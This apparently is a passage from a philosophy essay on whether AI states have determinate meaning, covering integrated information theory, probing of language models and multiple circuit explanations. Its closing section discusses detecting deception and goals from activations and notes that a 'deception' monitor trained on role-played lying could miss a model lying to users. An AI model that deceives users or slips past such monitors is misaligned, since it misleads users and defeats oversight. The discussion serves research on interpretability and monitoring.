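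We can't use these theories to judge our two computers until we know whether either is conscious. If both had the same experiences, their thoughts would have the same content regardless of the hardware, but if neither had any experiences, their symbols would have only derived content.

### Meaning as causal structure

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, says which physical systems are conscious. It also makes the strongest claim for physical organisation of any theory considered so far, because it identifies meaning with a system's internal causes and effects. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, sum up the idea as "the meaning is the feeling". What an experience means to someone is what it feels like, and the theory accounts for both by the same causal structure. In outline, the analysis goes as follows:

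1. Describe a system as a set of units that are on or off, and work out how likely each next state would be if we put the system into any given state.
2. Measure how much of the system's causal influence on itself would disappear if we divided it where division does the least damage. Among overlapping sets of units, the one that loses the most is the *complex*, the physical basis of an experience.
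3. For each group of units in the complex, find the cause and effect that it specifies within the complex. If dividing the group would destroy some of this, the group contributes a *distinction*.
4. Find the *relations* between distinctions, which occur where their causes or effects overlap.

According to the theory, the distinctions and relations together form the *Φ-structure*, which is the experience and its meaning. The theory assigns each distinction and relation a number that measures how far it depends on the parts working together, and takes their sum, Φ ("phi"), as the amount of consciousness.

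Mayner and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated networks, B1 and B2. Each has eight units that copy a row of eight sensors, four detectors that each respond to five neighbouring units, and one unit at the top that comes on when any detector does. The networks differ only in what their detectors tend to respond to:

| Pattern | Detector in B1 | Detector in B2 |
|---|---|---|
| 01110 | on | on |
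| 01100 or 00110 | on | off |
| 00100 | off | on |

B1 detects a short line segment, and B2 detects an odd number of active units in the centre. When the sensors show 01110, every unit in B1 is in the same state as its counterpart in B2. The Φ-structures still differ, because the detectors would respond differently to other patterns. According to the theory, the same activity therefore means "segment" in B1 and "centred odd" in B2. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that even inactive elements matter under this theory. The theory's supporters therefore accept that changing an unused connection can change an experience, which many people find hard to believe.

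A stimulus can trigger a meaning but does not supply it. To measure how far a stimulus is responsible for a state, Mayner and colleagues compare the probability of the state given that stimulus, *p*, with its average probability over all possible stimuli, *q*. If *p* is at least as large as *q*, the *triggering coefficient* is

*t* = log₂(*p*/*q*) / log₂(1/*q*)

The coefficient is 1 if the stimulus guarantees the state and 0 if it makes no difference. In one test of B1, a pattern containing a segment gave the top unit a coefficient of 0.83, which corresponds to raising the unit's chance of being on from about 44% to about 87%. If the same state arose in a dream, the coefficient would be near 0, but the meaning would be the same.

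### Same program, different meaning

On this theory, two machines that run the same program can differ completely in meaning. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes an example from Tononi and Christof Koch. In one network, signals loop back and the parts depend on one another, so Φ is above zero. A larger network gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but its signals travel only forwards and Φ is zero. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a small computer that simulates another system, and concludes that a computer could behave exactly as we do without sharing our experience.

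*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that an ordinary computer would probably break down into many small parts instead of forming one complex, whatever software it ran. An artificial brain made of silicon could be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural one. The material itself does not matter, so our transistor and water-pipe computers would have the same meanings if their parts affected one another in exactly the same ways. If they were wired differently from each other, running the same program would not make their meanings alike. A program is therefore not enough under this theory, as Searle also held, but the theory specifies the causal powers that he left vague.

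Critics doubt that anyone could test this. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues put forward the *unfolding argument*. For any network with loops, we can build a network without loops that gives the same outputs over a limited period. If the first network reports seeing red, so does the second, yet the theory implies that only the first could be conscious. Experimenters usually rely on such reports to find out what people experience, so no report could show that the theory is right about this difference. Defenders answer that the theory starts from features we each find in our own experience. That is a reason to propose the theory, but other people may describe those features differently, and critics can also dispute the step from the features to the mathematics.

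The mathematics has consequences that many researchers reject. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have an enormous Φ, although it does nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid could be conscious. Calculating a Φ-structure is also extremely difficult. Mayner and colleagues could compute only part of it for their 13-unit networks, and they assumed that each network was irreducible. Even in this partial calculation, B1 had 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations with all its units off.

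Even if the theory is right about consciousness, it does not follow that causal structure alone fixes what a state represents. Mayner and colleagues tested B1 in three environments. The first often produced segments three units long, and B1 responded to one. The second produced only segments of two units, which sometimes overlapped by accident to look like one of three. The third was random noise, in which the pattern occurred by chance. B1 went into the same state each time, so on their theory the experience and its meaning were the same in all three cases.

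Only the first environment contained a source of three-unit segments for the experience to represent. The lack of such a source in the other two does not make B1's intrinsic meaning false, because that meaning does not imply that one exists. Mayner and colleagues accept that intrinsic meaning need not refer to anything outside the system. They expect evolution, development and learning to make a brain's meanings correspond to important features of its surroundings, though not in any simple way. If so, causal structure might determine what an experience is like for the system that has it, but we would need to know the system's history or environment to say whether the experience is true of the world.

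## Determinate content in language models

A language model turns the name of a city into a pattern of activation. Suppose researchers find a direction in the model's activation space along which activity is higher for northern cities than for southern ones. The activity might represent latitude, how people write about the cities, or which words are likely to come next.

These candidates can come apart. Rome is slightly further north than New York, at about 41.9 degrees against 40.7. Suppose most writers assume the opposite, because Rome has milder winters. The model now reads "Compared with New York, Rome lies further", and the next word depends on who wrote the text. Whether the model's state is right depends on which content it has:

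| The state puts Rome | The text goes on | If it represents the next words | If it represents how most people write | If it represents latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| south of New York | "south" | right | right | wrong |
| south of New York | "north" | wrong | right | wrong |
| north of New York | "south" | wrong | wrong | right |
| north of New York | "north" | right | wrong | right |

A forecast of words consists of probabilities, so "right" in the third column means only that the word that came next had a high probability in the forecast. Unless something determines which column applies, there is no fact about whether the model has made a mistake about Rome.

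### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and talking by telegraph. A clever octopus that has never seen anything on land taps the undersea cable and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can respond suitably to a message about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the signal with coconuts.

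They also expected the octopus to be found out when A, facing an angry bear, asked how to make a weapon out of sticks, because it would not know what to say. Current models give sensible advice about bears, so the story was a poor guide to what training on text could achieve. But good answers can have an unexpected source, so they do not show that the models represent bears.

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked for 7 × 2, Hans tapped his hoof fourteen times, but he was responding to his handler's unintentional cues. Anyone who guessed from the tapping that a state in his brain represented fourteen would have been wrong. When a child passes a test of reasoning, we can rely on the child's brain being much like an adult's. Grzankowski points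 out that we have no such background knowledge about language models, so we need to look inside them.

One might reply that a model does have an indirect link to coconuts, because its states correlate with the word "coconut" and people use the word when coconuts are around. Williams doubts that this link is enough, because people also write about things that are absent, fictional or long gone.

### A board and a map

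In the influential early paper *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board and flip any opposing discs they trap. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but after training on millions of randomly generated games, it almost never proposed an illegal move.

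Li and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict what was on each square from the model's activations. It was wrong less than 2% of the time. They also changed the activations until the probe's output for a chosen square switched to a different disc, and compared the moves the model now favoured with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, the model got 0.12 moves wrong per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

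The first probe had to be non-linear, which means it did more than add up weighted activations. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe works very well if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by whether they are black. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, so both fit the same information. But "mine or my opponent's" is the more convenient format because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players.

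This is good evidence that the model tracks the board and uses it to choose moves. It is weaker evidence against the octopus argument, because the position in an Othello game follows from the list of moves, whereas the latitude of Rome can't be worked out from the word "Rome".

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama-2 models, already trained on text, the names of tens of thousands of real places. They then trained linear probes to predict the places' coordinates from the models' internal activations. In the worldwide dataset, the probe for the largest model accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it was not trained on. They had similar success with dates, such as the years in which historical figures died.

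Some directions in these models therefore vary with latitude. However, newspapers often mention neighbouring cities together, so a model that learned only which names appear in similar contexts could also form something like a map. Williams raises the same possibility for colours. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models arrange colour words somewhat as people arrange colours, but this may be a side effect of how people use the words. Newman objected that structure alone matches too many things. Here, the pattern of people's writing is a second structure that matches, and it does so because people write about the world.

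Comparing models with one another does not remove the difficulty. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that larger models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, even when one model handles text and another images. They suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that agreement about similarity does not establish what any state represents. They also cite work from 2026 in which correcting for chance matches removed much of the reported agreement. Two text models could agree perfectly and both wrongly place Rome south of New York because they learned from the same mistaken writers.

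### From decoding to use

A probe may find information that the model itself ignores. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals carry information about which object a person is looking at, though in a form that needs a lot of further processing. A powerful enough decoder could extract that information, but only by doing much of the processing that the brain normally does. Baker and colleagues also distinguish information that is easy to use from information that a system actually uses.

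Jacqueline Harding's 2023 paper on language models sets out criteria that take this into account. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, summarise them as follows. A state represents a property, in the context of a task, if:

- *Information:* the state carries information about the property.
- *Use:* the system uses that information to perform the task.
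- *Misrepresentation:* the state can misrepresent the property.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes are evidence that the first criterion holds for latitude. Testing the second requires changing the state and observing the effect. Yida Chen and colleagues did this in 2023 with two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When the text mentioned Tokyo, for example, they pushed the activations towards or away from the values a probe associated with Tokyo's coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, and pushing them closer helped slightly.

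Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that some models answer questions about capitals partly by adding a particular vector to their activations. The same vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" could turn "China" into "Beijing". It had no effect in 37% of cases, so it was at most part of the mechanism.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a more detailed study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found a group of features associated with Texas in the steps between the question and the answer. When they suppressed these features and substituted the activity of the corresponding California features, recorded from a different prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried,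 so this is evidence about particular cases rather than a general description of how the model recalls facts.

The Texas features are hard to interpret as just a prediction of the next word, since the next word was not "Texas". But they might represent the state of Texas or only the way people use its name. People write that Sacramento is the capital of California, so the experiment would probably have come out the same either way.

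Geiger and colleagues suggest how an intermediate state might get its content. In their example, a child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the shapes match if and only if the faces do. A simple network could do this with one state for each pair. If we assume that the inputs represent shapes and faces and that the output represents the verdict, then the causal role of the state for the faces gives it the content "those two faces have the same expression". This state could also misrepresent the faces. If we forced it to its "different" value while both faces were smiling, the network would give a wrong answer.

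We could treat the Texas features the same way. If "Dallas" and "Austin" refer to the two cities, then the features that lead from one to the other plausibly represent Texas. This argument depends on whether a model's words refer to anything.

### Borrowed reference

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a language model's words may refer to things in the world. A person who picks up the name "Aristotle" from other people can use it to talk about Aristotle, even if most of what the person believes about him is false, because a chain of earlier uses connects the name to him. If ants happened to trace "Aristotle" in the sand, the marks would refer to nobody. But people wrote a model's training text to talk about things, and the words may keep their connection to those things when the model uses them.

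Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if someone has the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Most of their examples support the first premise. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She means the animal, but the object is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and takes her to be talking about sports equipment. Most people would still say that her statement was false, so her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about.

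Deferring to other people does not remove the need for intentions. If Sita overhears the sentence and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat it was about, what she reports depends on what the original speaker intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument beyond ambiguous words. Linguistic conventions are arbitrary, and more than one may be available. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a shoe or a car, depending on whether the speaker is speaking Canadian or British English. They conclude that even an unambiguous word needs an intention that connects it with one convention rather than another.

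Their first premise seems too strong. A railway station's announcement system can join recorded phrases into "The train to Leeds is delayed by twelve minutes". Perhaps nobody intended to say that about this train, yet the announcement has a meaning and can be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could point to the general intentions of the people who set up the system. If those are enough to give the announcement its meaning, the general intentions of a company that offers a chatbot to the public may be enough to give the chatbot's output meaning too.

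The second premise also needs more support. A model that writes about a bat in the window may go on to recommend calling a wildlife rescuer, and some internal state must make it recommend that rather than a new handle for the bat. Part of the dispute between the two sides is whether such a state counts as an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely partly on the claim that models learn from text alone, which is no longer true of many models.

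If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's words get their reference from people who had already used them to refer. We could then call the answer "Rome is further south than New York" false. But this would not establish that the direction inside the model represents latitude, because a speaker can use a word correctly without having any particular internal map. Havlík (2023) argues in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* that even a machine that only follows rules for symbols must identify each symbol and its place in a sequence, which he calls minimal semantic content. If this is content, it is about the symbols, so it supports the text-only reading of the direction at least as well as the latitude reading.

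### What training rewards

Williams applies the exploitation condition to language models, so on his account a direction can represent latitude only if its match with real places helps the model succeed at its task. But we can describe that task either as giving correct answers or as producing likely words. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has not spread. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails at naming the capital but succeeds at predicting what people write.

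Following Shea, Williams looks at the process that stabilised the model's behaviour. Most models begin with *pre-training*, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This reinforces false statements that people often make, just as it reinforces true ones. Many models then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. If the people prefer true and helpful answers, Williams argues, the truth of past answers helps explain why the model now behaves as it does. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière similarly argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that this kind of training can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world.

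This seems right when the people giving feedback know the facts or look them up. But if they too believe that Rome is further south than New York, they will reward the mistake. The training then fits "say what these people will accept" better than "say what is true". The two lead to the same answer on most questions, so the history of training may not determine which description is correct, much as a frog's history does not clearly determine whether it represents "fly" or "food".

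The type of training also doesn't determine which correspondence the model uses. A model with only pre-training might rely on real geography to predict text. For example, when imitating a writer who is bad at geography, it might retrieve the true capital and then give a different answer. And a model trained on human feedback might still rely mostly on patterns in writing.

Williams therefore proposes altering the arrangement of a model's states in two ways, once to match the world more closely and once to match the statistics of language more closely, and comparing which change improves performance more. Researchers would need cases where the world and the statistics differ, such as Australia, if people mention it more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. They would also need to score a model with only pre-training on the probability it assigns to the text, and a model trained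 to be truthful on whether its answers are true. Chen and colleagues' study does not meet these requirements, because they altered only the match with real geography and scored models with only pre-training on whether they gave the correct country.

### Images and actions

Unlike the octopus, models that take in images or control machines are not limited to text. Michael Ahn and colleagues connected a language model to a robot in 2022. If someone tells the system about a spilled drink, it can break the job into steps, find a sponge and take it to the spill. Whether it succeeds depends on where the sponge is, regardless of what anyone has written about sponges.

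Images can also make a test more demanding. Havlík considers a program that draws "a red circle on the sea" by choosing from three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. It has only 27 possible pictures and can pick the right one by matching words to a list. A current image generator can draw the scene in indefinitely many ways, so a list of ready-made answers is a much less plausible explanation of its success.

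Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to refer to the world. Adding a camera does not change the content of a state that plays no part in using the camera. For a direction in the model's activation space to represent latitude, it has to contribute to a task in which latitude matters.

Suppose a model installs solar panels in different cities and sets each panel's tilt according to the model's activity along the direction. Over a year, a fixed panel usually collects close to the maximum sunlight if its angle from the horizontal roughly equals the latitude. If the model places Rome too far south, the panel there produces less electricity, and the model can adjust after reading the meter. This correction depends on the sunlight the panel collects and would be the same whatever people wrote about Rome. The case that the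 direction represents latitude is now much stronger than the case for either text-only reading.

Some indeterminacy remains even here. At noon on the equinox, the sun's height above the horizon is 90 degrees minus the latitude, so the state might represent that height instead of latitude. If the model also used the state to work out distances between cities, latitude would explain its success more simply. The more tasks a state contributes to, the fewer contents will fit all of them.

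### Several explanations of one network

All of this assumes that researchers can identify the computation in which a state takes part. Recent work has shown that several computations may fit the same network. A simple example is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. The table shows four quantities that a network might work out on the way:

| *a*, *b* | *a* or *b* | not both | *a* without *b* | *b* without *a* | XOR |
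|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could compute the exclusive or of *a* and *b* by checking that "*a* or *b*" and "not both" are both 1, or by checking that at least one of "*a* without *b*" and "*b* without *a*" is 1. The two methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps have different contents.

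Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search systematically through the possible explanations. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 parts, or *circuits*, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

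They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested this with *interchange interventions*. They ran the network on one input, replaced the activity of certain neurons with their activity on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the neurons.

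Larger networks generally had more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though there were usually still many. The reduction gives some hope for determinate content in language models, which use the same components for a great many purposes.

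*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. If we allow any mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. Two of the assumptions allow the mapping itself to carry out the algorithm, as it did for Putnam's rock. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input and compute what the algorithm would do with it. The second is that in every layer some pattern of activations leads to each possible output, so the mapping can select a pattern that produces the output the algorithm requires.

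Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then selects one. A flexible mapping passed the intervention test perfectly even for untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task.

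One of several proposed restrictions is to allow only linear mappings. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear mappings scored nearly perfectly only once the model was fully trained, so their scores reflected the model's abilities much better than those of flexible mappings did. Geiger and colleagues add that, as of 2025, nobody had found a step of a computation that a pre-trained language model encodes non-linearly. That is a reason to try linear mappings first, but researchers who look only for linear codes are unlikely to find any others. Sutter and colleagues also admit that they cannot justify the restriction in principle.

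A mapping should also work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible mapping on names that weren't in its training data, it did badly. Requiring this generalisation seems better motivated, because it doesn't assume a particular code and it excludes mappings that have only memorised the answers. Méloux and colleagues consider preferring the smallest circuit, but doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

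Two studies from 2026 reach conflicting conclusions about how much the choice between circuits matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small language models. The task was to copy a sequence, so a model given A B C D A B C should produce D. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare. But a circuit found with rare tokens generally also worked on common ones, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared did at least 99% as well as a full circuit. The same methods did detect a difference in a control task where the models used two different rules.

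Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied one task in one model, GPT-2 small, and varied the method of analysis, using only settings from published software. Among the 7,561 analyses that produced a result, 73.2% of pairs led to conflicting summaries. The most common summary attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. The circuits they found also behaved differently from one another, so they were not just different implementations of the same computation. Circuits of a fixed size agreed with one another more than random circuits did, so the results were not simply random. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results suggest that changing the examples may be harmless, but Mahale's suggest that changing the method often is not.

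Both studies are mainly about vehicles, since they concern which parts of a network do a job. Two researchers could disagree about which layers do the job and still agree that the model represents the order of the names. The rival algorithms for XOR threaten determinate content more directly, because they assign different contents to the intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation of a network if several allow us to predict and control it. Prediction and control may be enough for an engineer who wants to repair a fault, but they are not enough when one explanation implies that there is a fault and another implies that there isn't. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that matches a simple algorithm on every input but one. A more complicated algorithm with that exception built in matches the network perfectly, and under that description the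 network makes no mistake. Similarly, a direction that puts only Rome in the wrong place fits "latitude, except for Rome" better than it fits "latitude".

As with plus and quus, we need a reason to prefer the simpler description. One possible reason, which Geiger and colleagues mention, is that the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. Any model that has learned from its mistakes about latitude, such as one that adjusts solar panels after reading a meter, would meet this condition.

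### Reading beliefs and goals

People who want to know whether a model is honest would like to read its beliefs from its activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that some language models have directions that separate true statements from false ones. They took care to distinguish truth from how probable a sentence is as text. But a direction could pass that test and still represent what most people believe, or what the people who gave the model feedback would approve of. Testing a true statement that most people reject, perhaps "Rome is further north than New York", helps to separate these possibilities.

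Researchers can build such tests only when they know the answers. If they want to use a model to judge whether a new drug is safe, they may have no cases that separate the truth from what well-informed people would say. They then have to assume the direction still represents whatever it represented on easier questions. That assumption is more reasonable if the direction has passed tests in many unrelated subjects and if changing it affects the model's actions as well as its statements.

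Goals raise the same difficulty. If people consistently rewarded a model for answers that were both true and pleasing, its training fits the goals of telling the truth and pleasing people equally well. A direction that is active before such answers could represent either goal. To find out which, researchers would have to test the model where the truth is unwelcome, then see whether the direction is active before true answers or pleasing ones, and what changes when they alter the direction. Even if they find no direction for a goal, the model may still pursue it, because goals can be tacit.

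Labels that come from a narrow set of examples are especially doubtful. Suppose a company finds a "deception" direction by comparing a model's honest answers with answers it gave when told to play a liar. Every deceptive answer also involved playing a part, so a monitor built on that direction might flag a short story about a swindler and miss a model that lies to its users without playing a part.
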